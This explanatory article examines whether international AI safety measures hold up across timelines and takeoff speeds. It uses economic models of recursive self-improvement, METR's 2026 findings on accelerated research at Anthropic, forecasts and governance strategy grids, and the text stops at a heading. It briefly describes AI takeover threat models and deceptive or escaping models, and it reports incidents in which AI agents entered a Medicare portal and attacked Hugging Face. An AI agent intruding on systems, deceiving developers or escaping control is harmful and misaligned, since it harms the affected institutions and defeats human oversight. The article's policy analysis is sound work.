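# Do international AI safety measures that suit any level of alignment difficulty also suit any timeline and takeoff speed?

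## The measures, and what timelines and takeoff speed mean

International AI safety measures are joint or coordinated efforts by governments to keep advanced AI from causing large-scale harm. Proposals range from emergency hotlines between governments to treaties that cap the size of AI models. The case for some of them depends on alignment difficulty, the disputed technical question of how hard it is to make very capable AI systems reliably pursue the goals their developers intend. Alignment is easy if ordinary training methods and some care are enough, and hard if systems keep acting against their developers' intentions after years of research. Nobody yet knows which will be true of future systems, so measures that make sense either way are appealing. There is a good case that four types of measures make sense in both cases.

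- Incident channels are agreed lines through which one government warns another of a serious AI incident. The same line serves when criminals turn an obedient model on a hospital network and when a model escapes its developer's control.
- Verification research looks for ways of checking that the parties to an agreement on AI keep to it, for instance by tracking advanced chips. Hard alignment might lead governments to limit the training of new models, easy alignment would still leave them wanting limits on military uses, and neither kind of limit means much without checks.
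- Shared testing and scientific assessment means that experts from several countries examine the same AI models and report jointly on the evidence. Tests can expose a model that deceives its developers as well as one that faithfully helps a would-be poisoner.
- Institutions with legal powers are public bodies that can demand information from AI companies, inspect them or stop a dangerous project. Where alignment is easy, such a body has to make careless firms use the known methods; where it is hard, the body may have to hold every firm back until methods exist.

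A measure is robust if it is worth adopting under every assumption in a stated range. The four families of measures could plausibly be robust to alignment difficulty, but that does not make them robust to timing. Timing here means both how soon very powerful AI arrives and how abruptly it improves from there.

In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, the political scientists Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) made a similar claim about a range of governance regimes. They compared three ways states might govern AI with military uses: a non-proliferation regime with norms of use, as for nuclear weapons; verified limits on development; and an international monopoly, with a single body controlling the most advanced systems. They thought it was too soon to say which was most feasible, but argued that several policies would yield a high return under all three. Governments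 could work out how existing institutions might serve each regime, study how broad agreements grow out of small ones, and develop technical means of monitoring advanced chips. They thought any regime would probably include some form of verification, and chip monitoring makes it harder for a state to race past agreed limits in secret and lets later inspectors intrude less.

That argument covers a range of regimes but includes no dates. Emery-Xu and his co-authors' models for agreements that start small are the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which grew out of talks between the United States and the Soviet Union and now has 190 signatories, and the Financial Action Task Force, a body against money laundering that began in the G7 and has 40 member states. Both needed decades to reach that size, and Emery-Xu and his co-authors remark that the speed of AI progress leaves norms little time to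 evolve. A policy that would help under every regime can therefore still come too late, whichever regime holds.

### Three separate questions

A timeline is the time from now until the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. A short timeline is under five years, a medium one is five to twenty, and a long one is over twenty, unless an author defines the terms differently, as authors often do. Emery-Xu and colleagues set a lower bar, counting AI as transformative if it rapidly transforms an existing area of social or economic life. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a Forethought research note on how to divide effort, measures timelines to the full automation of AI research, which happens in 2027, 2035 and 2045 in its short, medium and long cases.

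Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts weeks or months, and a slow one lasts years. Timelines and takeoff speed are correlated, since whatever makes progress difficult tends to delay human-level AI and slow the takeoff, but one doesn't determine the other. If progress stalls until the 2040s and someone then finds a far cheaper way to train models, the takeoff could be fast despite the long timeline, because the world would already be full of powerful chips. If AI systems match human researchers in 2028 but every further advance waits on chip factories that take years to build, the takeoff would be slow despite the short timeline.

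Alignment difficulty is separate from both timeline and takeoff speed. A training method that keeps one model honest might work on its successors with little change, in which case alignment would be easy even if the takeoff lasted six weeks. A short timeline doesn't necessarily make alignment hard either. Forethought's researchers suggest that today's way of building AI may be unusually safe, because models learn first from human writing and so gain a detailed grasp of human values; on a short timeline, superhuman AI is especially likely to be built this way. The same researchers expect a fast takeoff to raise the risk that AI systems seize control, since developers plan to use weaker, trusted models to supervise stronger ones and would have less time to react. The added risk comes from having less time to solve the alignment problem, which may itself be no harder than in a slow takeoff.

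### How AI research could speed itself up

The usual argument for a fast takeoff starts from the size of the research workforce, which is a few thousand people for the most advanced AI models. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) considers what happens when AI systems can do that work. The group behind the paper includes the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. According to GovAI's summary of the same title, companies could copy these AI systems and run them in parallel, which might add the equivalent of millions of researchers. Those systems would help build better successors, and the effective workforce would grow again. The group uses "intelligence explosion" to mean years of AI progress in months or less.

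Whether the loop runs away depends on its strength. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give a condition for it. They begin with algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less computation to train a model to a given level; the computation needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. The condition then needs three quantities, each of them an elasticity, meaning the percentage by which one thing changes when another rises by one percent:

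- *s* is the rise in the rate of new algorithmic improvements when existing efficiency rises by one percent. It captures whether past discoveries make the next ones easier or harder.
- *c* is the rise in the capability of AI models when efficiency rises by one percent.
- *r* is the rise in the rate of new improvements when the capability of AI models rises by one percent.

With the number of human researchers and the supply of chips unchanged, progress accelerates by itself when *s* + *r* × *c* is greater than 1. The threshold is 1 because the growth rate is the flow of new improvements divided by the existing stock, so it rises when the flow grows proportionally faster than the stock. When the flow grows more slowly, the growth rate falls and progress gradually stalls. In an invented example where *s* is 0.4, *c* is 1 and *r* is 0.4, the sum is 0.8, and each gain in efficiency leads to a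 smaller proportional gain afterwards. If *r* doubles to 0.8 because AI has become more useful to researchers, while *s* and *c* stay the same, the sum is 1.2 and growth speeds up.

In industries from farming to semiconductors, *s* is well below 1 because ideas get harder to find. Without the second term, AI research would therefore fall short of the threshold, and full automation does not guarantee that the term will be large enough. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" bring an intelligence explosion, but in the model of Cunningham and his co-authors, diminishing returns or a bottleneck can prevent one.

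Chips are one likely bottleneck. Researchers have to test their ideas, and the tests use a large part of a company's computing power, so a million automated researchers sharing today's chips might spend most of their time waiting. Training data could run short. Human judgement may also slow progress if AI systems handle most of a project but can't choose well what is worth trying. Companies or regulators may keep people in the process even after machines could replace them. Each of these would lower *r* as the others grew, so an acceleration could begin and then die down.

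The loop might also work but stay narrow. AI systems could become very good at making AI training more efficient while improving much less at running a hospital or designing a factory. Takeoff would then look rapid by measures of AI research, but the outside world would change more slowly, and officials who watched only one of the two would misjudge the date.

### Evidence on takeoff speed in late 2026

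In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues also tested their condition with what they called a back-of-the-envelope calculation. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests into one score, and calculated that acceleration sustains itself if one more point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimated the actual gain since the launch of coding agents at about 9%. By this estimate, the loop was too weak to sustain itself, though it had been getting stronger.

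The 9% is based on engineers' reports of their own gains, which are weak evidence. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and assesses their risks, had already criticised such evidence that spring in its review of a February risk report by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's staff survey gave poor support for the company's conclusions, partly because people answering such surveys are badly calibrated. If engineers overrate the help they get, the true return is even lower. Two of the economists, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, nevertheless wrote in a July note for METR (2026) that they did not find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming and could not rule out an extended, rapid acceleration.

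More direct evidence came in November, after METR had spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that the comparison period ran from March 2024 to October 2025 and that the estimate covers well-specified tasks. METR thought the true factor could lie anywhere between 1.3 and 3. The passage quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives a factor of 1.9 on Anthropic's benchmark index alone, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the change, and it attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI.

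Anthropic's earlier published figures were lower. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, the company estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in its September documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. It later gave 1.7 for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5. METR's figure of 1.9 is higher because it includes models that Anthropic had not released, so the difference does not show that research sped up between the two estimates.

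The doubling is uncertain for several reasons. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may make AI look more capable than it is, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more exceptional than it is. METR saw no bottleneck likely to stop progress within twelve months, but its view of bottlenecks had changed several times during the work, and it placed no confidence in that conclusion. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's staff did not fully agree, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted many of the findings but said that the size of the speed-up was hard to determine, in a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid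 Slowdown Calls* (2026).

It is unclear whether even Anthropic has crossed its own threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". Its safety rules define this as a pace twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with AI as the plausible cause. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's findings as showing that Anthropic has already crossed it. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. Her reading also depends on the comparison period, because if 2024 and 2025 were slow years, the pace may not yet be double the fastest earlier rate.

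A doubling in the pace of progress would not by itself show that a fast takeoff had begun. If a new tool made every researcher twice as productive but never improved after that, progress would run at double speed and the takeoff would still be slow. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a "reproduction number", loosely based on the one in epidemiology, which compares the strength of the self-improvement feedback with how quickly further progress gets harder. Above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones in later development cycles. Progress can be fast even when the number is below 1, and a system can pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration. So the METR finding makes a fast takeoff more likely but does not establish that one has begun, and a year without noticeable acceleration would not have ruled one out.

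Some results point the other way. METR asked six AI models to further speed up the training of a small language model, starting from a version that human volunteers had already improved in dozens of steps. The models had up to $10,000 to spend and made only small contributions, The Decoder reported. The test probably did not include the unreleased models behind METR's November figures, because the starting version dates from March 2026 and Anthropic finished training those models between July and October. Still, the result suggests that AI may help less where people have already made the easy improvements. Chan and his co-authors also acknowledge that hardware limits, work that is hard to automate and diminishing returns could stop or prevent an intelligence explosion, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026).

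### Forecasts of the date

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has moved its forecasts both later and earlier within a year. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025), published that December, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had, in good part because the researchers had come to expect less help from AI in the meantime. By April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, had brought Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. That is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. In August the dates barely moved, but Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admitted "huge weaknesses" in their original method. It extrapolated the length of the coding tasks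 that AI can complete, but nobody knows what length would amount to an automated coder.

Within a week of METR's assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. A company would rather rely on such a system alone than employ the best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

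Even the most aggressive version of the forecasters' model had assigned less than a 4% chance to the speed-up that they now infer from METR's work. A surprise that large requires a revised forecast, but the model that failed to predict it is a weak guide to how much to revise. The forecasters also tried several other methods, which gave results from February 2027 to mid-2028. Those methods are not independent, since most draw on METR's estimate or on figures that Anthropic reports about itself. The forecasters say they published in a hurry and warn of possible errors.

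The new dates are of limited use to a government for two reasons. One is that the first milestone is an event inside a company, whereas transformative AI requires the world to change. How long that change takes after the milestone depends on takeoff speed, whether the new abilities extend beyond AI research, and how quickly people put them to use. The other reason is that the dates assume nobody substantially slows development on purpose.

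That assumption is already somewhat doubtful. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, and that it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones. He also asked Congress to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on every leading developer. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post hostile to the company, objects that no outsider saw the original date or can check the new one. A six-week delay would hardly change a forecast. A mandatory wait before each generation of models could matter much more in a fast takeoff, where several generations might otherwise appear within months.

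Ordinary obstacles could also push the dates back by years. Cunningham and colleagues point out that past algorithmic progress depended on ever more computation, and electricity, capital or the growth of the wider economy may limit the supply. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it relies on the decisive events happening in 2027 and has no fallback if they come later.

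## How timing changes what a measure is worth

Mowshowitz's warning about badly timed plans also applies to agreements between governments. A measure can come too late, or so early that it has decayed by the time anyone needs it. How much this matters depends partly on what people mean by a robust measure.

### Two meanings of "robust"

A measure is robust in a weak sense if adopting it never leaves the world worse off than doing nothing, apart from the money and effort spent. It is robust in a strong sense if it is worth that money and effort whatever happens. A fire extinguisher is robust only in the weak sense, because it does no harm but is of no use if the house never catches fire. Emery-Xu and colleagues made the strong claim when they argued that certain policies would yield a high return under all three of their governance regimes.

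A measure can be useful at every level of alignment difficulty and still be useless on some timelines. Suppose two governments fund research on how to verify limits on AI, and they would want this research whether alignment is easy or hard. If the research takes five years and transformative AI arrives in two, the governments will have spent the money but won't yet be able to verify the limits.

A measure that is harmless at every level of alignment difficulty can still do harm at some takeoff speeds. Suppose an international body tests the leading AI models once a year and reports on what they can do. The reports leave governments better informed, regardless of whether the models turn out to be obedient or deceptive. But in a two-month takeoff, the latest report might describe models several generations old. A government that relied on it could feel safer than it would have with no report,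 and might let a dangerous project continue.

The strong test is hard to pass when it covers timing, because transformative AI could in principle arrive next month, when hardly any new international measure would be ready. A measure that fails the test may still be an excellent use of money if the cases in which it works are likely enough.

### A simple model

The following model is an illustration made for this reference and does not come from published research. It uses six quantities:

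- *T* is the timeline in years.
- *D* is the length of the takeoff.
- *L* is the lead time, from the decision to build the measure until it works.
- *R* is the response time, from an event until the working measure has produced an effect.
- *S* is the shelf life, defined as a half-life: the time in which the measure loses half its value if nobody maintains it.
- *v* is what the measure would be worth if it were ready, up to date and instantaneous.

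If the measure is finished in time, meaning that *L* is no greater than *T*, its net value is

*v* × 2^(−(*T* − *L*)/*S*) × max(0, 1 − *R*/*D*) − cost − harm.

If *L* is greater than *T*, the measure contributes nothing, and only the cost and any harm remain.

The term with the power of 2 represents decay. The measure is ready *T* − *L* years before transformative AI arrives, and its value halves every *S* years after that point. Halving is more realistic than a fixed yearly loss if each cause of decay removes a share of the remaining value. For example, some of the trained staff may leave every year, or new chips may replace part of the stock that inspectors know how to check.

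The term with *R* and *D* is the share of the takeoff that remains once the measure takes effect. The "max" only stops this share from falling below zero. The term assumes that the harm the measure could prevent is spread evenly over the takeoff. It overstates the value of slow measures if most of the danger comes in the first weeks, and understates it if most of the danger comes near the end.

A measure that is robust to alignment difficulty isn't necessarily robust to timing, because alignment difficulty affects only *v* and the harm. Even if *v* is equally high whether alignment is easy or hard, a bad combination of *T* and *D* can still multiply it by zero.

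Some strategies that Forethought discusses differ mainly in how long they take to have an effect. Its researchers think outreach to high school and college students is worth much less if AI research is fully automated by 2027 than if that happens in 2035 or 2045. The same goes for backing candidates for junior political offices, who need years to reach influential positions, and for building a community of AI safety researchers in China. By contrast, detailed plans that use techniques already available are worth most on short timelines.

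### Two worked cases

Take a system for verifying an AI agreement by monitoring advanced chips, and suppose that it needs five years to build and then loses half its value every four years. Both numbers are guesses. Before the takeoff term, the system keeps the following share of its value:

| Transformative AI arrives after | Share of value kept |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 0 |
| 5 years | 100% |
| 9 years | 50% |
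| 13 years | 25% |
| 19 years | about 9% |

The system is worth most if advanced AI arrives just after it is finished. It would be worth nothing if AI arrived a year earlier than that, but would lose only 16% of its value if AI arrived a year later. Finishing the system late is therefore much worse than finishing it early by the same amount, so there is reason to start soon even if short timelines are not especially likely.

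Forecasts are too uncertain for anyone to aim at the best date. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing one parameter of the AI Futures Project's model could move the predicted arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The parameter governs whether the length of the tasks AI can complete grows faster than exponentially. If these dates instead marked the arrival of transformative AI, and work on the verification system began in 2026, the system would keep none of its value for an arrival in 2028, 84% for 2032 and 4% for 2049.

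The other case is an incident channel, for which response time matters more than lead time. If a warning takes 84 days to lead to action, a delay that has occurred in a real AI incident, then in a 30-day takeoff the channel is no more useful than having no channel, because the takeoff is over before anyone acts. The channel keeps half its value in a takeoff of 168 days, 77% in a takeoff of one year and 92% in a takeoff of three years.

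The share of a measure's value that remains is the product of the shares left after each kind of loss. In a one-year takeoff, a verification system that is four years old and needs 84 days to expose a violation would keep half of 77% of its value, or about 38%. Building the system faster would not help if the takeoff lasted only a month, because the takeoff would end before the system could expose a violation. A quicker response would also not help if the system were still unfinished.

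### Where the model is too simple

Maintenance changes the results most on long timelines. If transformative AI arrives in year 19, a neglected verification system keeps 9% of its value, but one completely overhauled in years 9, 13 and 17 would be only two years past its last overhaul and would keep 71%. Governments would have to keep paying for this through seventeen years without transformative AI. Beginning to build in year 14 would be cheaper, but only someone who knew the arrival date could plan that way. Forethought's researchers likewise warn that people can't always postpone work for long timelines without losing something.

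In the model, a measure also has no value until it is finished. Some measures are useful sooner. A government with a register of its advanced chips but no way to tell what they compute could at least notice when chips went missing. If value grew in proportion to the time spent building, the verification system would be worth 20% of *v* after one year. Other measures do little good until they are complete. A direct line is useless if officials answer at only one end, and a half-successful moratorium can be worse than none.

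A crisis could shorten the lead time. If negotiation takes two of the five years needed for verification and engineering takes three, a frightening incident might bring *L* down to about three years by getting governments to agree within weeks. It would speed up the engineering much less, since factories need time to make new hardware however urgent the demand. A crisis could also hinder agreement, because governments that blame each other for an incident may stop negotiating. In a fast takeoff, the first convincing crisis may come when only weeks are left.

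Two further simplifications affect some measures more than others. The model counts only a measure's value during the takeoff, so it leaves out the smaller disasters that an incident channel could prevent in the years before. It also treats *T* and *D* as fixed, so it suits a telephone line better than a moratorium, whose purpose is to change them.

### Which strategy suits which timeline

In December 2024, Martin, Bullock and Katzke (2024), in *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies*, compared three strategies across both alignment difficulty and timelines. These are broad programmes rather than single measures:

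- Cooperative development relies on national and international rules to keep careful developers ahead of careless ones. The careful developers build defences, such as better cybersecurity and protection against engineered diseases, before dangerous systems spread. No single project dominates.
- Strategic advantage means that the United States or a group of allies takes control of its AI companies and races to build aligned AI first. It then uses its lead to hold off rivals and rogue systems.
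- A global moratorium slows or stops the most advanced development everywhere, through international control of large training runs, to buy time for research on alignment and for better governance.

Martin and his co-authors call timelines to transformative AI short if they are under 5 years, medium if they are 5 to 20 years, and long if they are over 20 years. They count AI as transformative when it can fully replace a human remote worker at any economically or scientifically relevant task. They rate alignment difficulty on a scale of ten levels. At levels 1 to 3, current methods such as training a model on people's ratings of its answers are enough. Levels 4 to 7 need methods that are still experimental, such as tools that detect what a model is representing internally. At levels 8 to 10, alignment needs fundamentally new approaches or is impossible.

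They published their preferences as a heat map, and their written explanation of it comes to roughly this:

| Alignment | Short timeline | Medium timeline | Long timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (1–3) | Strategic advantage, or a moratorium if the timeline is extremely short | Mostly cooperative development | Cooperative development |
| Moderate (4–7) | Strategic advantage or a moratorium | Cooperative development with more sophisticated rules; a stronger case for strategic advantage at levels 5–6 | Cooperative development |
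| Hard (8–10) | Moratorium | Moratorium, especially under ten years | Cooperative development |

Cooperation suits long timelines because laws, shared standards and defensive technology take time to develop. Martin and his co-authors rule it out on very short timelines because the incentives to race or break agreements are too strong. Strategic advantage becomes more attractive on short timelines because a centralised project can act quickly, and because it can do less to speed up a race that is already near its end. Adopting this strategy decades too early would provoke an arms race without securing the lead. A moratorium is the best strategy when alignment is very hard because it then makes no difference who builds the AI first, a situation Martin and his co-authors call a "suicide race".

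In every row of the table, the preferred strategy changes with the timeline. The long-timeline column is the only one in which the same strategy is preferred at every level of alignment difficulty. So a policymaker who was sure of having more than twenty years could choose a strategy without knowing how hard alignment is, but that choice would be a poor guide to what to do if there were only three years.

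The grid is less informative about individual measures, because an option that comes second can still be useful and one measure can serve several strategies. Martin and his co-authors call effective verification essential to a moratorium, and it would also help cooperating states trust each other. A verification system might therefore remain useful when governments change strategy, provided it is ready.

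They also consider how easily governments could switch strategies. Governments can move from cooperative development to either of the other strategies, most simply to a moratorium by gradually tightening controls. Strategic advantage is hard to leave because the race will have damaged the trust that the alternatives need. When timelines are uncertain, they lean towards recommending the more flexible strategy if circumstances allow.

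The rankings are the judgement of three people who reviewed the literature and talked to experts, and the individual cells are not based on data or calculation. The grid also assumes that all three strategies are feasible and that the reader has no initial preference among them. Martin and his co-authors admit that this last assumption is unrealistic. They think governments would be easiest to persuade to adopt cooperative development and hardest to persuade to adopt a moratorium.

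### What takeoff speed adds to the grid

The grid has no axis for takeoff speed, but Martin and his co-authors discuss it for each strategy. They think cooperative development works best in a slow takeoff, which gives regulators time to learn and defensive technology time to spread. They think it might also succeed in a faster takeoff if leaders had AI systems to help them forecast and make decisions, but with more danger. Strategic advantage suits a fast takeoff, in which one project can make decisions alone and turn a small lead into a lasting one.

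They see a different danger when takeoff is fast compared with the rate at which AI technology spreads between countries. The leading project can then get very far ahead of the rest, and every state has more reason to race. International agreements are most necessary in that situation, but there is also the least time to make them. If rivals can copy each advance quickly, ordinary deterrence might keep the peace without a strong agreement.

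Martin and his co-authors call the position of a moratorium "somewhat paradoxical" because people propose one mainly out of fear of a fast takeoff, but states need time to agree on it and set up enforcement. Martin and his co-authors conclude that a moratorium is most viable either as a precaution in a slow takeoff or as a reaction in a fast one, when the danger quickly becomes obvious to all the major powers.

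It is doubtful that governments could react in a fast takeoff if they had prepared nothing. In a 30-day takeoff, they would have to recognise the danger, negotiate, and shut down training everywhere within a few weeks. Martin and his co-authors make a more promising suggestion elsewhere, that states could agree in advance to begin a moratorium once AI systems pass a set point, such as being able to replace human scientists completely. Negotiation would then be part of the lead time, and only the shutdown would count towards the response time. The agreement would still need a test that detects the set point early enough.

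### Uncertainty and unequal stakes

Each cell of the grid gives a strategy for a known timeline and alignment difficulty. When the comparison appeared online, one reader objected that this makes the other strategies look better than a moratorium in cases where they are not. Governments don't know how hard alignment is, and the reader thought that even a modest chance of hard alignment justifies a moratorium, because a misaligned AI would do far more damage than a delay. The reader made an exception for a moratorium with a reasonable chance of preventing beneficial AI forever.

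To illustrate the objection with invented numbers, suppose there is an 80% chance that alignment is easy. Suppose also that cooperative development loses nothing if alignment is easy and 100 units if it is hard, while a moratorium loses 10 units either way. Cooperation is better in the more likely case, but its expected loss is 20 units, compared with 10 for the moratorium.

One author replied, agreeing that the grid's preferences are conditional on certainty and that a moratorium would probably do better in a full calculation with probabilities, especially if short timelines or hard alignment got substantial weight. The author added that a government can only choose to attempt a moratorium. If the attempt failed, a country that had given up its lead might lack defences against someone else's misaligned AI.

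Suppose instead that the attempt in the invented example succeeds half the time, and that failure leads to a loss of 15 units if alignment is easy and 100 if it is hard. The expected loss is then 32 for a failed attempt and 21 for the attempt as a whole, which is slightly worse than cooperation. Both sides accept how bad misalignment would be, so they disagree mainly about how likely a moratorium is to succeed and how much damage a failed one does.

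Other readers disagreed about how long a moratorium would last. One thought that limits on large training runs would delay dangerous AI by a year or two at most, since better algorithms would soon make it possible on small computers. Another expected many years to pass between the first superintelligence from a multi-billion-dollar project and one that runs on a few consumer chips. In the timing model, this is a dispute about *S*, and a government that agreed with the first reader would want to begin a moratorium only shortly before it was needed.

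The objection about certainty also applies to single measures. A fair comparison weights each combination of *T* and *D* by its probability, and *T* and *D* are not independent.

### Why longer timelines probably go with slower takeoffs

Martin and his co-authors argue that, given where AI stands today, a longer timeline logically implies a more gradual rise in capability. A longer timeline does imply a lower average rate of progress before transformative AI arrives, but we can't directly infer the pace afterwards from that average, so the argument is weaker than it sounds.

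According to Forethought, AI could speed up its own progress by improving software, designing better chips, or helping to produce more chips. Software can change within days, but chip production is slower because it depends on factories. Forethought expects AI to automate the faster processes earlier, so an early takeoff would probably come from software improvements alone, while a late one would rely more on hardware.

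The amount of computation that human-level AI requires also affects both when it arrives and how fast takeoff is. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* defines takeoff as the time from AI that can do 20% of the world's cognitive work to AI that can do all of it. Its median estimate of the requirement is 10^36 computing operations with the algorithms of 2020. If the median were 10^31, a hundred thousand times less, takeoff would be significantly faster, with about a 40% chance of lasting under a year and a 70% chance of lasting under three. A lower requirement would let developers reach human-level AI sooner and would shorten the time between the later stages.

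The AI Futures Project found the correlation between short timelines and fast takeoff in its December 2025 simulations. In 17% of all runs, improvements in AI's choice of experiments were enough to make each doubling of its contribution to research take no more than about 70% as long as the one before. At exactly 70%, any number of doublings would take less than about 3.3 times as long as the first alone, though progress would eventually reach some limit. The share was 35%, still a minority, among runs in which a superhuman coder arrived in 2027. However, the forecasters deliberately linked some of the model's parameters, so part of the correlation is an assumption.

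Daniel Kokotajlo, one of those forecasters, was not sure that the correlation is real. He expected chips to have piled up on a long timeline, and he also thought the first methods to reach human level would probably waste computing power. Researchers could then make them far more efficient in a short time, making the takeoff extremely fast. A moratorium on research that let chip production continue could have the same effect when it ended, as Martin and his co-authors also warn.

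A gradual takeoff might bring transformative AI sooner, because systems that are useful early attract money and speed up research. But believing that takeoff will be gradual is a reason to expect a longer timeline. Someone who believes this expects AI to transform much of the economy before it reaches human level. They will therefore take the absence of such changes as a sign that human-level AI is far away, an inference that someone who expects an abrupt takeoff can't make.

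On balance, a moderate correlation between timelines and takeoff speed seems likely, and it affects quick and slow measures differently. Suppose that transformative AI arrives in either three or nine years and that takeoff lasts either 30 days or a year, with even odds on each. For two measures, the calculation below compares independent odds with a perfect correlation, in which early arrival always coincides with fast takeoff. The first measure is the verification system described earlier, which takes 84 days to respond. The second takes only a year to build but loses half its value every two years.

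| Measure | Average value kept if timeline and takeoff are independent | Average value kept if they are perfectly correlated |
|---|---|---|
| Five years to build, 84-day response | 10% | 19% |
| One year to build, 84-day response | 11% | 2% |
| One year to build, 7-day response | 25% | 22% |

The correlation helps the slow measure, because the timeline on which it is ready also leaves time to use it. It hurts the quick measure with an 84-day response, which is ready for the early arrival but can't act within 30 days. Cutting the response time to a week recovers most of the loss. A measure meant for short timelines therefore has to be ready early and work quickly, whereas one that takes many years to build can more often respond slowly and still be useful.

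It is uncertain how likely the hardest combination is. In December 2025, Eli Lifland, another of the forecasters, gave a 30% chance that AI would go from automating all coding to superintelligence in under a year, and a 60% chance that it would take under three years. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project changed its model to include the time developers need to train a new system before they benefit from better software, which made very fast takeoffs less likely in the model. Brendan Halstead, who forecasts with them, also set a minimum takeoff length of six months in a quarter of his simulations, to allow for delays the model might miss. In a six-month takeoff, an 84-day channel would keep 54% of its value.

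## Hotlines and incident notification channels

The 84-day delay in these examples comes from Australia. On 18 June 2026 an AI agent belonging to OpenAI entered a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and the Australian government learned of it on 10 September. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), this happened during an internal training and evaluation exercise, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed individual patients' records. A direct line between governments might have done little to shorten the delay, because somebody must first notice the problem and decide to report it.

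### From detection to action

A warning about an AI incident has to get through six steps before it does any good:

1. **Detection.** The developer notices that one of its systems has done something it shouldn't have. Sometimes the victim notices first.
2. **Attribution.** Investigators work out which system was responsible and whether a person ordered it to act.
3. **Domestic reporting.** The developer tells its own government.
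4. **Judgement.** An official compares the incident with a threshold and decides whether the other country should hear about it.
5. **Delivery.** The warning reaches someone abroad who has the authority to respond.
6. **Action.** The receiving government decides whether to believe the warning, then does something about it, such as disconnecting a network or calling off a retaliation.

A hotline directly speeds up only the delivery of messages. It can help a little with attribution, since the two governments can compare what they know, and it can help officials act a little sooner, since they are quicker to believe a message from a sender they can identify. It doesn't help anyone detect an incident or make a company more willing to call its own government.

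Tracing an AI attack to its source can take days. The attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, ran from 11 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July, nine days after it began. If the victim had been a Chinese company, Beijing could have known about an intrusion from abroad for the four days between disclosure and attribution, while no official in Washington could explain it.

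Christopher LaRoche, a researcher who wrote about the planned US–China hotline in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, worries about AI agents getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. He thinks it is unclear how either government would then assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes him as calling a hotline "a step in the right direction" for such cases.

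A hotline would still have been of some use between 16 and 20 July, because officials could have said that they had ordered nothing and were investigating. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai has proposed a military hotline for AI incidents partly for this purpose. According to BOL News' *US-China military AI race raises alarm over nuclear escalation*, officials could use the line to explain that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation before the other side treated it as deliberate.

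However, a government that had ordered an attack would also blame a runaway AI. A denial is more believable if the sender provides technical records or visibly shuts the system down, but the records may reveal how a company's best models work, which neither government wants its rival to know. Paul Triolo, who follows Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that an incident channel could stay useful when tensions are high, but that how long it lasted would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

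### The Cold War hotline

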